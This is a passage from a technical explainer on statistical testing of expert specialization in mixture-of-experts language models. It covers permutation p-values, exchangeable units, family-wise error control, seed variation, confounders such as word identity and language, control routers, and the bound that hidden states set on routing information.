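Sampling error alone pushes mutual information (MI) above zero, so a researcher who finds an MI of 0.02 nats needs to know how often chance would produce a value at least that large. A permutation test estimates this by repeatedly shuffling the category labels, which breaks any real link between category and expert, and recalculating the MI each time.

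### The procedure

1. Compute the MI from the real labels.
2. Shuffle the labels among the items and leave the routing record as it is. Each category keeps its original number of items.
3. Recompute the MI.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are $m$ shuffles, and count the number $b$ that give an MI at least as large as the real one.
5. Report

$$p = \frac{b+1}{m+1}$$

If category is unrelated to routing, the real labelling is one more random arrangement. Its MI is equally likely to have any rank among the $m+1$ values, so it ranks highest with probability $1/(m+1)$ and in the top two with probability $2/(m+1)$. The same procedure works for Jensen–Shannon distance or any other statistic that grows with the association.

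With very few items, it is possible to list every labelling. Suppose a router sends three nouns to expert 1 and three verbs to expert 2. There are 20 ways to label three of the six words as nouns. The real labelling gives the highest possible MI, 0.693 nats, and so does the labelling that swaps nouns and verbs. Two of the 20 labellings therefore reach the observed value, so $p$ is 0.1. Six words are too few to reach the usual 0.05 threshold, even when the router separates nouns from verbs perfectly.

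Many software packages report $b/m$ instead. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show that this makes false positives too common. If there is no association, $b$ is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to $m$, so a test that rejects when $b/m \le \alpha$ has a false-positive rate of

$$\frac{\lfloor m\alpha \rfloor + 1}{m+1}$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. With 20 shuffles and a threshold of 0.05, the rate is 9.5%. With 1,000 shuffles it is 5.1%, which hardly matters, but at a threshold of 0.001 it is 0.2%, twice what it should be.

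The error is most serious when a study runs many tests. Phipson and Smyth give the example of 30,000 genes, each tested with 1,000 shuffles. About 30 genes would get a p-value of exactly zero even if none had any effect. Any correction that multiplies p-values by the number of tests would leave those values at zero.

Counting the real labelling among the shuffles is correct for controlling the false-positive rate, which concerns only cases with no association. Brainder's *Biased, as it should be* (2013), a post on a brain-imaging statistics blog, summarizes Pesarin and Salmaso's objection that if the association is real, the observed statistic doesn't come from the chance distribution and shouldn't be pooled with it. In that case, counting the real labelling raises the p-value by at most $1/(m+1)$.

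The formula is exact if no shuffle repeats another or the original, as *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves under fairly general conditions. In practice researchers draw each shuffle independently, so repeats are possible and the formula slightly overstates $p$. The overstatement matters only when there are few possible labellings. With about 1,000, Phipson and Smyth put it at 2% for a p-value of 0.05.

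### The smallest possible p-value

With 1,000 shuffles, the smallest p-value the formula can give is 1/1001, or 0.000999. Gopinath and colleagues got this value in all four mixture-of-experts layers of a small English–German model when they compared tokens in three grammatical categories, because no shuffle reached the observed MI in any layer. The p-values were identical even though the MI was 0.0207 nats in the last of those layers and 0.1148 in the layer with the strongest association. With 100,000 shuffles, the p-values might all have fallen to 0.00001 without any change in the routing.

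With a large sample, even a trivial association can also get the smallest possible p-value. For 12,000 tokens split equally among three categories and each routed to one of eight experts, the bias formula from the previous section gives an average chance MI of about 0.0006 nats. About one shuffle in 1,000 exceeds 0.0015 nats. (For independent tokens, twice the sample size times the chance MI roughly follows a chi-square distribution, here with 14 degrees of freedom.) An observed MI of 0.002 nats would therefore usually get the smallest possible p-value, although knowing the expert would remove less than 0.2% of the uncertainty about the category.

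A paper should therefore report both the MI and the average MI over the shuffles. Extra shuffles help when $p$ is close to a threshold, because 1,000 shuffles leave a standard error of about 0.007 when $p$ is near 0.05. According to Phipson and Smyth, the only harm in using too few shuffles is lower statistical power, provided the p-value comes from a valid formula.

### Choosing what to shuffle

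The result of a permutation test depends above all on which items exchange labels. The test assumes that, without a real association, any rearrangement of those items would have been as likely as the one observed. Statisticians call such items exchangeable. Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues (2014) describe this as the method's essential assumption in *Permutation inference for the general linear model*. Exchangeability is slightly weaker than independence, because items that are all equally correlated are still exchangeable. Tokens in a text rarely meet even this weaker condition, since two occurrences of "because" resemble each other far more than either resembles "walked".

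Suppose the 12,000 tokens in the example are 120 word types with 100 occurrences each, and each category contains 40 of the types. Suppose also that the router sends every occurrence of a word to the same expert, assigned without regard to category. On average, an expert receives five word types from each category, but by chance one expert might get eight of the nouns and three of the verbs.

That expert's token counts show 800 nouns and 300 verbs, but the router made only 11 choices, each of which appears 100 times in the log. The difference would be very unlikely to arise by chance if the counts came from 1,100 independent choices, but 11 choices are much weaker evidence.

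MI depends only on shares, so counting every word 100 times leaves it unchanged. Its expected value is therefore the chance value for 120 observations, not for 12,000:

$$\frac{(3-1)(8-1)}{2 \times 120} = 0.058 \text{ nats}$$

Shuffling token labels scatters the 100 occurrences of each word across all three categories. The shuffled MI then averages 0.0006, about a hundredth of the MI this router produces without using category. The token-level test therefore rejects the null hypothesis almost every time, with the smallest p-value it can produce.

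The remedy is to shuffle labels over word types. Each shuffle assigns the labels noun, verb and adjective to 40 of the 120 types each, and all 100 occurrences of a word take its new label.

| Items that exchange labels | Number of items | Average MI by chance (nats) | MI that 5% of shuffles exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 12,000 | 0.0006 | 0.001 |
| Word types | 120 | 0.058 | 0.10 |

An MI of 0.058 is now unremarkable, but an MI of 0.2 would still be strong evidence of a preference. The word-type test can detect a real preference, but only one that holds across many different words.

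In this example, the token-level test correctly rejects its null hypothesis, which is that each token's expert is independent of everything, including the word. But this rejection is not evidence about nouns and verbs.

Real routers also respond to context, so occurrences of a word don't all go to one expert, but much weaker consistency can still make a token shuffle misleading. Suppose two occurrences of the same word share an expert 21% of the time, compared with 12.5% for unrelated tokens. The correlation in whether each expert is selected is then 0.1. For words with 100 occurrences each, this increases the variance of a category's expert shares by a factor of $1 + 99 \times 0.1 = 10.9$, which raises the chance MI to about 0.006. Fewer than one token shuffle in 1,000 exceeds even a quarter of that value.

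Gopinath and colleagues describe their test as "sentence-level", but each test sentence has one marked token and one label, so shuffling sentences is the same as shuffling the 12,000 marked tokens. These tokens repeat a small vocabulary. Gopinath and colleagues count 21 distinct marked words in 3,000 English sentences with subordinating conjunctions, and 17 in 1,500 sentences testing auxiliary agreement. The very small p-values therefore don't show whether the router responds to the categories or to the particular words in them.

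Phipson and Smyth warn against a similar mistake in genetics, where researchers can shuffle either genes or tissue samples. They recommend shuffling samples when there is a choice because genes, though much more numerous, are usually not independent of one another.

### Sentences and documents

If every token in a group must have the same label, a permutation test should shuffle labels between whole groups rather than individual tokens. For noun and verb labels, the group is usually the word type. For German and English, or mathematics and fiction, it is the document. Tokens in one document share a topic, an author and a layout, and the router may respond to any of these.

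Winkler and colleagues call such groups exchangeability blocks and describe two ways to shuffle them. Whole-block shuffling moves labels between blocks and keeps everything inside a block together. Within-block shuffling moves labels only among items in the same block. *Multi-level block permutation* describes this as redefining the basic exchangeable unit from a single observation to a block.

Within-block shuffling is useful when every document contains several categories. Suppose an analyst compares questions with statements, and interviews contain many more questions than encyclopedia articles do. An expert that receives more tokens from interviews will then seem to prefer questions. Shuffling labels only between sentences of the same document keeps the number of questions in each interview fixed. The preference for interviews therefore raises the shuffled MI too, and no longer counts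 as evidence of a preference for questions.

Winkler and colleagues require blocks of equal size for whole-block shuffling, but word blocks differ in size because a few words make up a large part of any text. An analyst can still shuffle category labels among word types if frequency is unrelated to category. If verbs tend to be more frequent than nouns, the analyst should swap labels only between words of similar frequency. Unequal frequencies also reduce the amount of evidence. If one word accounts for half the tokens, the sample provides roughly as much information about category as a sample of fewer than four equally common words, no matter how many rare words make up the other half.

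Routing can depend on both the word and the document in the same data. The same noun occurs in many documents, and each document has many nouns, so no simple shuffle keeps both kinds of group intact. Winkler and colleagues handle this by estimating the unwanted effect first and shuffling what remains. For routing, an analyst could subtract each document's average use of an expert from the record of each of its tokens, then shuffle labels over word types. The remainders can be negative, so MI no longer applies, and the analyst would compare category averages by their squared differences. The test is approximate because estimating the document averages makes the remainders slightly dependent on one another.

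Larger blocks also limit how small $p$ can get. Winkler and colleagues note that $B$ whole blocks allow at most $B!$ rearrangements, many of which may change nothing. Ten documents can be ordered in 3.6 million ways, but if five are German and five are English, there are only 252 different labellings. MI stays the same when the two labels are swapped, which leaves 126 distinct results and a smallest possible p-value of 0.008. Adding documents would lower this minimum, but sampling more tokens from the same ten would not.

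### Searching over thousands of experts

The test described so far gives one result per layer. Researchers often want to know which experts prefer a category, so they test every expert in the model. For a model with 48 layers of 128 experts, that means 6,144 tests. If no expert has a real preference, about 307 will still pass a significance threshold of 0.05 by chance and be counted as "specialists". A paper that shows the ten most striking ones can look convincing even though routing doesn't depend on the categories.

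Brain-imaging researchers face the same problem because they test each of the thousands of small volumes, called voxels, that make up a scan. *Nonparametric permutation tests for functional neuroimaging* (Nichols and Holmes, 2002) is a practical guide to permutation methods that account for all those comparisons. The same methods can be applied to experts.

1. Compute a score for every expert from the real labels, such as the MI between category and whether that expert ran.
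2. Shuffle the labels once, over the correct units, and recompute all 6,144 scores from that same shuffle.
3. Record only the largest score.
4. Repeat to get $m$ of these maxima.
5. For each expert, count the maxima that are at least as large as its real score, add 1, and divide by $m+1$. The result is its corrected p-value.

The correction works because there is at least one false positive exactly when the largest chance score exceeds the threshold. *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement*, another brain-imaging paper, gives this justification. If only 5% of the maxima exceed the threshold, the chance of at least one false positive among all 6,144 experts is therefore 5%. Statisticians call this controlling the family-wise error rate.

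The threshold is still valid when some experts have real preferences. Brainder's *Why the maximum statistic?* (2017) explains that the maximum over all tests is at least as large as the maximum over any subset of them, so a threshold high enough for the whole model is also high enough for the experts without a preference.

The test allows the experts' scores to depend on one another. In a layer that runs a fixed number of experts per token, one expert can be selected more often only if others are selected less, and neighbouring layers read similar hidden states. Each shuffle gives every expert the same shuffled labels, so the maxima reflect these dependencies.

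A Bonferroni correction, the best-known alternative, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 6,144 experts, each p-value must be at most 0.05/6,144, or about 0.000008. A permutation test needs at least 122,879 shuffles to produce a p-value that small. With only 1,000 shuffles, Bonferroni would reject nothing, however strong the preferences. A maximum-statistic p-value could still be as low as 0.000999, well below its threshold of 0.05.

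*Multiple testing* (2026) compares the Bonferroni correction with the maximum-statistic method in a small example with ten tests, 120 permutations and a threshold of 0.1. The smallest uncorrected p-value was 2/120. Bonferroni multiplies this by ten, giving 0.17, so it rejected none of the ten null hypotheses, while the maximum-statistic method rejected two. In simulations, *Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall–Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence* (2011) found that a stepwise version of the maximum-statistic method had 20% to 250% more power than a stepwise Bonferroni correction. The gain was largest with many strongly correlated tests, so the gain for experts would depend on how correlated their scores are.

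The scores must be comparable across experts, or the experts with the noisiest scores will set the threshold for all the others. Winkler and colleagues make this point about voxels, and it also applies to $D_e$, the measure from the previous section of how far an expert's mix of tokens differs from the whole text's. Chance alone makes $D_e$ much larger for rarely used experts, so they would supply nearly all the maxima, and a real but moderate preference in a busy expert would go undetected. Chance scores vary less between experts for the MI between category and whether the expert ran. If they still differ because some experts respond more to particular words, an analyst can subtract the mean of each expert's shuffled scores from its scores and divide by the standard deviation of those shuffled scores before taking the maximum.

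Researchers who only need a list of candidates for further experiments can accept a few false positives. They can control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the experts on the list. The usual procedure sorts the p-values, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$th smallest is at most $0.05k/6{,}144$, and accepts those $k$ experts. With 1,000 shuffles, the smallest possible permutation p-value is 0.000999, so at least 123 experts must reach it before any of them passes.

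Splitting the data keeps the search across experts from biasing the test of a single expert. The analyst uses half of the word types or documents to pick the most promising expert, then tests only that expert on the other half. If the claim is about word categories, the two halves must not share word types. Otherwise, a word arbitrarily assigned to the expert would contribute to the apparent preference in both halves.

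### Variation between training runs

Every shuffle described so far uses the routing record of one trained model. A small p-value supports the claim that this model's router treats the categories differently on text like the sample. It cannot show whether repeating the training from different random starting weights would produce the same preference.

Gopinath and colleagues trained one model on English first and introduced German gradually, and trained another on a constant mixture of the two. In the layer with the strongest association, the MI for German tokens was 0.144 with the gradual schedule and 0.112 with the mixture. They checked this difference with a bootstrap, which recomputes it on random resamples of the data, and found a 95% confidence interval of 0.021 to 0.045 ($p = 0.001$).

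Then they trained both models again with a second random seed, which sets the starting weights and other random choices. The German MI was now 0.063 with the gradual schedule and 0.213 with the mixture, so the difference had changed sign and was more than four times as large. The confidence interval had been correctly calculated, but it reflected only how much the result would vary with other test sentences, not with other training runs. Gopinath and colleagues therefore withdrew the comparison for individual languages.

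They kept another conclusion, that the gradual schedule makes routing more balanced between the languages. The gap between English and German MI was 0.042 and 0.084 in the two runs with the gradual schedule, and 0.534 and 0.135 in the two with the mixture. The exchangeable units for testing a claim about a training schedule are the trained models, and there are only four here. If the schedule made no difference, there would be a 1/6 chance that the gradual schedule had the two smallest gaps. The result is suggestive, but two runs of each kind could not have produced strong evidence. With four runs of each, complete separation in either direction would occur by chance with probability 2/70, or about 0.029.

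Even retraining with the same seed may not reproduce the routing. *MoE Pretraining* (2026) examined the effect of dividing the same training run differently among processors. This produces tiny rounding differences, which change the router's choice when two experts are nearly tied, and the runs then diverge. The final models were equally good, but most routing decisions differed, and the models had diverged about 80% as much as they would have with a new seed.

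Changing the layout 10% of the way through pretraining altered the final model far more than changing it at 84%. Models that branch off from a shared run late in training are therefore poor substitutes for independent runs.

These results concern individual routing decisions, and a broader pattern could still recur across runs. An analyst can compare a layer's total MI directly between runs, since it doesn't depend on how the experts are numbered. Because that numbering is arbitrary, claims about single experts require matching them between runs first. *PRISM* (2026) trains a mixture-of-experts vision model to imitate several existing "teacher" models. It pairs up experts across seeds with Hungarian matching, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the best total agreement. After matching, the same broad pattern of which experts served which teacher appeared in every run, most clearly in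 the early and middle layers.

Matching experts between two models can also create some agreement by itself. Eight experts can be paired in 40,320 ways, and the best pairing will look fairly good even if the two sets of routing profiles are unrelated. A fair comparison shuffles the category labels in one model, again over word types or documents, and repeats the matching after every shuffle. The preference has recurred only if the real profiles agree better than the shuffled ones do after matching.

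## Ruling out word identity, frequency and language

A permutation test over the right units can show that a routing preference is unlikely to be a sampling accident, but the preference may still be due to a confounder, a variable correlated with the category. If most verbs in a sample come from German text and most nouns from English text, a router that separates the two languages will seem to separate verbs from nouns. The usual confounders in routing data are the word itself, its frequency, its position, the language, and the source or format of the text.

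### Conditional mutual information

One check is to measure the association only among tokens that share the same value of the confounder. Conditional mutual information does this for every value $z$ of a confounder $Z$ and averages the results, weighting each by its share of the tokens:

$$I(E;C \mid Z) = \sum_z p(z)\, I(E;C \mid Z = z)$$

The result is the information that the category adds about the expert once the confounder is known.

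In this invented sample of 1,000 tokens, a layer has two experts and runs one of them per token.

| | Tokens | Sent to expert 1 | Sent to expert 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English nouns | 400 | 320 | 80 |
| English verbs | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| German nouns | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| German verbs | 400 | 80 | 320 |

With the languages pooled, expert 1 receives 68% of the nouns and 32% of the verbs, and the MI is 0.066 nats. Within each language, however, it receives the same share of nouns as of verbs (80% in English, 20% in German), so the MI conditional on language is 0. The pooled difference is real, so more data would not remove it, and with enough words even a shuffle over word types would reject the null hypothesis. Shuffling labels only between words of the same language removes the problem.

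Pooling can also hide a preference. Suppose the sample has equally many nouns and verbs in each language. Expert 1 receives 80% of the nouns and 20% of the verbs in English, and the reverse in German. The pooled MI is 0, but the conditional MI is 0.193 nats.

An identity connects the two cases:

$$I(E;C \mid Z) = I(E;C) + I(C;Z \mid E) - I(C;Z)$$

If every category has the same mix of languages, the last term is 0. The middle term cannot be negative, so the conditional MI is at least as large as the pooled MI. Language can therefore mask an association with category in a balanced sample, but it cannot create one. Gopinath and colleagues balanced their test set this way, with 2,000 items per category in each language.

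Pooling languages in an unbalanced sample distorts results more in some layers than in others. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared how four models routed English sentences and their translations into 12 languages. Routing differed most from English in the first and last layers and least in the middle ones, as Chen and colleagues also found in Qwen3-30B-A3B. The pattern was clearest in Qwen3. In OLMoE, which was trained on English, most languages did not show it, but French and Chinese did. A grammatical preference found in pooled text is therefore most suspect in early and late layers. Translated text is the natural check for a claim about language itself, because it holds the content fixed.

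### When the word determines the category

Conditioning on the word can't show whether routing depends on grammatical category if every word in the sample belongs to only one category. The category never varies among occurrences of "because", for example, so the MI between category and routing within that word is 0. The same holds for every other word, so the conditional MI is 0 whatever the router does.

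The ordinary MI can't settle the matter either. When each word has one category, a category's routing is the weighted average of the routing of its words:

$$P_c(e) = \sum_w p(w \mid c)\, P(e \mid w)$$

A lookup table could assign each word to experts at random, in the proportions $P(e \mid w)$ found in the log, without regard to context. It would produce the same category-by-expert table as the real router, and so the same MI, entropies and distances. The analyst needs different data to distinguish the router from the lookup table.

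Words that occur in several grammatical categories let the analyst compare routing across categories while keeping the word the same. "Walk", for example, can be a noun or a verb. The surrounding words usually differ too, since the noun often follows "the" and the verb often follows "to", so the router might be responding to those words instead. Pairs such as "they liked her walk" and "they made her walk" at least keep the preceding word the same.

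This comparison needs many occurrences of each word. For a word with 100 occurrences as a noun and 100 as a verb, the bias formula gives an average chance MI of $63/400$, or about 0.16 nats, in a top-1 layer with 64 experts. Adding more words does not reduce this figure, because conditional MI is an average over words and each word brings its own bias. The analyst should therefore compare the result with the MI obtained after shuffling noun and verb labels among occurrences of the same word. Testing one expert at a time also reduces the bias, because each test then has only two outcomes, that the expert ran or that it did not.

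When few words are ambiguous, the analyst can instead train a classifier to predict the category from the routing of some words and test it on held-out words. If the router treated each word arbitrarily, the classifier would do no better than chance on the held-out words. Shuffling labels over word types, as in the previous section, tests the same idea without a classifier. The training and test words must also have no word pieces in common. Mixtral's tokenizer divides "humanities" into "human" and "ities", so a classifier trained on "ities" could easily use that piece to predict the category of any test word with the same ending.

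### Frequency, position, source and format

Words in some grammatical categories are much more common than words in others. A handful of determiners and conjunctions make up a large part of any text, while most nouns are rare. In *Hash Layers For Large Sparse Models*, Roller, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2021) assigned every item in a model's vocabulary to one fixed expert. Because of these frequency differences, random assignment left the experts unevenly loaded. Even when they assigned the most frequent tokens first, giving each to the least-used expert, a few tokens were too common for perfect balance.

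The same arithmetic applies to a learned router trained with a load-balancing loss. In a top-1 layer with 64 experts, an even share is 1.6% of tokens. If "the" makes up 5% of the text, perfect balance requires the router to divide it among at least four experts, but the router can still send every occurrence of a rare noun to one. Frequency alone could therefore give determiners and nouns different routing entropies. To control for frequency, the analyst can shuffle labels only between words of similar frequency, or sort words into frequency bands and condition on the band. The word counts should ideally come from the training text, but a large general collection is the usual substitute.

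Position can matter because some categories cluster at the start or end of a sentence or prompt. Bershatsky and Oseledets (2025), in *On the Spatial Structure of Mixture-of-Experts in Transformers*, trained a classifier about as simple as a router on token vectors at OLMoE's first mixture-of-experts layer. In sequences of 256 tokens, the classifier distinguished the first half from the second with 91.7% accuracy. It identified the exact position only 3.6% of the time and did no better than chance at distinguishing odd positions from even ones. The experiment shows that a router could extract rough position from its input, but not that OLMoE's router does so. A study of categories can match tokens on rough position, such as the quarter of the sequence they fall in, and doesn't need to match exact positions.

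The source of the text is harder to rule out, because researchers often define a subject by a dataset. Bandarkar and colleagues used sentences from a translation benchmark as generic text and compared them with a set of medical instructions and a set of mathematics word problems with instructions. Routing for both subjects differed most from the generic text in the middle layers, the reverse of the pattern for languages. But instructions differ from translated sentences in format and style as well as subject matter, and the comparison cannot separate these effects. A stronger design takes several subjects from one source, such as medical and legal questions from the same exam, and one subject from several sources. If an expert chosen using only one source shows the same preference on another, format becomes a much weaker explanation.

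Comparing different uses of the same token rules out word identity as the explanation for a difference in routing, but it doesn't control for the surrounding text. In *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) followed 500 colons through the 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Some introduced lists, some separated hours from minutes, and some marked types in Python code. The three uses took visibly different routes, which the colon itself can't explain. But the Python colons occur in code and the clock-time colons stand between digits, so the routes could differ because of the colon's function or because of the kind of text around it. Comparing type annotations with other colons in Python would help to separate the two.

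A comparison of routing logs can also appear to hold the word fixed when it doesn't. *Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) holds fixed the token that the model is about to produce. At the marker that ends an answer in Qwen, routing still separated ten mathematics problems, and less than 5% of nearest neighbours in routing came from a different problem. This shows that the produced token does not determine the route. But a model predicts each token while processing the one before it, and that earlier token may differ between problems. Ruling out word identity therefore requires matching the token that the router processed.

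### The same word in two senses

In *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models*, Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025) compared routing both for the same word used with different meanings and for different words placed in the same sentence. They tested six models from the DeepSeek, Mixtral and Llama 4 families, ranging in size from DeepSeek-V2-Lite (16 billion parameters) to DeepSeek-R1 (about 670 billion).

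For the first design, they took 1,000 sentence pairs from the Words-in-Context benchmark, in which both sentences contain the same target word. In some pairs it has the same sense, and in others a different one, as when a person carries camping gear and sound carries over water. They counted how many experts the two occurrences shared in each layer and corrected the count for chance. If $o$ of the $k$ selected experts are the same and the layer has $N$ experts, the score is

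$$\frac{o/k - k/N}{1 - k/N}$$

The score is 1 when all the experts match and averages 0 when each occurrence gets $k$ experts at random. In DeepSeek-R1, which selects 8 of 256 experts, two occurrences that share six score 0.74. In Mixtral, which selects 2 of 8, two occurrences that share one score 0.33. The correction assumes that all experts are selected equally often, which is rarely true, but the same error affects both kinds of pair and largely cancels when they are compared.

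In all six models, occurrences of a word with the same sense shared more experts than occurrences with different senses ($p < 0.001$, averaging over layers). If routing depended only on the word, there would have been no difference. The gap tended to be widest in the middle layers. Overall it was small, at a few hundredths on a scale where 1 is complete agreement, and even occurrences with different senses shared far more experts than expected by chance.

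In the first design, two sentences that use "carry" in the same sense are probably also about similar topics, so the extra overlap could come from the surrounding text rather than the sense of the word. The second design holds that text fixed by using SWORDS, a benchmark in which people judged possible replacements for a word in a sentence. In "My last show was glorious!", replacing "glorious" with "splendid" keeps the meaning, while replacing it with "notable" changes it. In all six models, replacements that kept the meaning shared more experts with the original word than those that changed it ($p < 0.0001$). The surrounding text alone can't explain this result, since it is the same for both replacements.

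A close synonym may also resemble the original word in frequency or form, which leaves a possible alternative explanation. Matching the two replacements on these would strengthen the result. The prompts also asked the model to define the target word in its context, which makes meaning unusually relevant, so the effect could be weaker when a model processes a sentence without that request. Because Olson and colleagues compared whole sets of experts, their result supports the claim that the router is sensitive to meaning, but not that a particular expert handles one sense.

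A raw difference between contexts would be much harder to interpret without the same-sense pairs. For example, *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports that in a model with very small experts, identical tokens go through 86% different experts depending on semantic context. The share due to meaning depends on how much the experts also differ between occurrences of a token with the same meaning.

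### Predicting part of speech from routing

In *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models*, Antoine, Béchet and Langlais (2024) tested whether routing alone can reveal a token's part of speech, such as noun or verb, in DBRX, Mixtral, Phi-3.5-MoE, DeepSeekMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and OLMoE. They ran each model on 5,000 English sentences, about 116,000 tokens with Mixtral's tokenizer, and labelled each token with the part of speech of the word it came from.

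For each part of speech and layer, they first found the $k$ experts that received the most of its tokens and calculated their combined share of its routing. In OLMoE the average share was 49%, compared with 12.5% if routing were even. This comparison exaggerates specialization somewhat, because experts that receive many tokens from every category raise all the scores. A second measure avoids this problem by comparing the mix of parts of speech at each expert with the mix in the whole text, and it also showed differences in all six models.

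A small neural network trained to predict a token's part of speech from the experts selected for it in all layers was right 75% of the time for OLMoE and 89% for Phi-3.5-MoE, the lowest and highest accuracies among the models tested. Always guessing "noun", the most common answer, would be right only 18% of the time, so routing carries information associated with part of speech.

But a baseline that uses only the word, and always guesses its most common part of speech, scored 0.91. Antoine and colleagues consider their own task harder because the network never sees the word. That is fair, but word identity could still explain the result. If routes identify words well enough, the network can learn which route belongs to "because" and which to "house", and label each correctly. They split the data by token, so the same words appear in training and test. A router that responded only to words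 could therefore have produced the accuracy of 0.89.

Two further analyses could separate the explanations. One would repeat the test with no words or word pieces shared between the training and test data. The other would test the classifier on tokens that the word-only baseline gets wrong, such as "walk" in its rarer role. The classifier should get many of these right if it picks up grammatical role, but would usually get them wrong if it only recovers the word from its route.

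The differences between models need similar caution. For Mixtral, the network's input has 64 numbers, two for each of 32 layers, which suggests that expert numbers were entered as numerical values rather than as categories. Expert 7 would then count as closer to expert 8 than to expert 2, although the numbering is arbitrary. This could make routing look less informative than it is, perhaps especially in OLMoE, which has many experts per layer.

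Routing was most concentrated for grammatical categories with few distinct forms. In OLMoE, the busiest eight experts took 65% of the routing for punctuation and 56% for coordinating conjunctions such as "and" and "or", but 39% for verbs and 36% for adverbs. Nouns, at 47%, fit the pattern less neatly. A router that responded only to word identity would tend to produce the same ordering.

### Control routers

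A control router shows what score a simpler rule would get on the same text. The simplest control picks experts at random, ignoring the token. Its MI comes only from sampling error, so a value too large for sampling error to explain can reveal a faulty calculation. Like shuffling the token labels, this control can't show whether a trained router responds to grammar or to words.

A stricter control freezes the router's matrix at its random starting values. Even an untrained matrix sends similar hidden states to similar experts, so it usually produces some association with category. In the English–German model, the layer with the strongest association had an MI of 0.115 with the trained router, 0.027 with a frozen one and about 0.002 with random selection.

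In *Towards an empirical understanding of MoE design choices*, Fan, Messmer and Jaggi (2024) found that a frozen router performed about as well as a learned one. They trained small models with four experts per layer on Wikipedia in four languages. Perplexity was 9.91 with a learned router and 9.81 with a frozen one, but rose to 11.75 when they drew a new random router at every training step. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference of 0.1 means little, but the rise to 11.75 is large. Fan and colleagues point out that the rest of a model can adapt to a frozen router, since training can shape the token vectors so that a fixed matrix divides them usefully.

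Subtracting a frozen router's MI from the trained router's therefore does not isolate what training contributed. The meaning of the control also depends on when the researcher froze the router, because the other layers can adapt to a router that stays fixed throughout training but not to random weights put into a finished model. Random weights can also be used to test how much a finished model's performance depends on its learned routing choices. *Scaling Vision with Sparse Mixture of Experts* (2021) describes doing this in an image model by replacing one trained router at a time with a random one.

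Hash routing isolates word identity by using a fixed table to assign each vocabulary item to an expert before training, so context has no effect on the choice. In 2021 Roller and colleagues used one such layer, with 64 experts, in a model trained on Reddit discussions. Its perplexity was 23.16, compared with 23.65 for a Switch Transformer with a learned router and 24.90 for the dense model on which both were based. Purely random tables did nearly as well, at 23.22. Tables that assigned similar tokens to the same expert did worse, at 23.90. Assigning experts by position gave no benefit over the dense model.

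Learned routers performed better in some of the other settings, including one with a much larger vocabulary, and the models were small by current standards. But the experiments show that expert layers can be useful even when the router doesn't respond to meaning or grammar. Good performance is therefore not evidence that a router has grouped tokens by category.

A hash router can still get a high MI for a grammatical category. Suppose there are 64 experts and a text is half conjunctions and half nouns. There are only five different conjunctions, all equally common, and the table happens to assign them to five different experts. There are thousands of different nouns, spread evenly over all 64 experts. Each of the five experts then receives 20% of the conjunctions but only 1.6% of the nouns, and the other 59 receive no conjunctions. The MI is 0.553 nats, 80% of its maximum.

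The table contains no grammatical information. Any five equally common words, each routed to a different expert, would give the same result, because five words can't spread over more than five experts. If both categories had 5,000 equally common words, the same kind of table would give a mutual information of only about 0.003 nats.

MI also rises only slightly, from 0.553 to 0.653, if the router really does group the conjunctions by sending all five to a single expert. For a category with few words, it is more informative to count how many experts its words share with one another and compare that count with the counts for other sets of words of similar frequency. The conjunctions share no experts in the hash example and one in the grouped example.

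## What a routing choice says about the hidden state

A learned router chooses an expert using only the hidden state, whereas a hash router looks up the word itself. The learned router's choices therefore cannot carry more information about a category than the hidden state does. High mutual information (MI) between category and expert may show only that the category is readable from the model's representation of the token.

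### Why the hidden state sets a ceiling

Let $X$ be the hidden state of a random token, $C$ its category and $E$ the expert that the router picks. The information that $X$ and $E$ jointly give about the category breaks down in two equivalent ways:

$$I(C;X) + I(C;E \mid X) = I(C;E) + I(C;X \mid E)$$

The router computes its scores from $X$ alone, so anyone who knows $X$ can work out $E$ and learns nothing more about the category from it. The second term on the left is therefore 0, which leaves

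$$I(C;E) = I(C;X) - I(C;X \mid E) \le I(C;X)$$

This is the data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory. The subtracted term is the information about the category that the router discards.

The hidden state also limits what routing can show, because in these language models it depends only on the current token and the text before it. In "The old man the boats", the word "man" is a verb, but nothing up to that point marks it as one, so the routing of "man" cannot show that it is a verb.

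The inequality holds for true values, but a biased estimate from a small sample can exceed the bound. The argument also needs adjusting for models in which a token's expert depends on other tokens, as when an expert is full and cannot take more tokens. Random noise in the router's scores does not invalidate the argument if the noise is unrelated to the category.

An invented example shows how much room the ceiling leaves. In it, the hidden state has two coordinates. The first is 1 for nouns and −1 for verbs, and the second is unrelated to part of speech and spread evenly between −2 and 2. A top-1 layer has two experts, and expert 2's row in the router's matrix is the negative of expert 1's.

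| Router's row for expert 1 | Nouns sent to expert 1 | Verbs sent to expert 1 | MI (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 100% | 0% | 0.693 |
| (1, 1) | 75% | 25% | 0.131 |
| (0, 1) | 50% | 50% | 0 |

All three routers receive the same hidden states, and the category can be read perfectly from those states, yet the MI ranges from its maximum to 0. A low MI therefore does not show that the hidden state lacks the category. A high MI shows that the hidden state contains the category and that the router's weights point in a direction correlated with it, but the calculation does not use the experts' weights. A simple classifier could find the same category in the hidden states of a dense model, which has no experts to specialize.

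### Close hidden states get close scores

Wang and colleagues turn the link between hidden states and routing into a bound. For two tokens with hidden states $x_i$ and $x_j$, the difference between their router scores satisfies

$$\|W_r x_i - W_r x_j\| \le \|W_r \Pi\| \, \|\Pi(x_i - x_j)\| + \|W_r (I - \Pi)(x_i - x_j)\|$$

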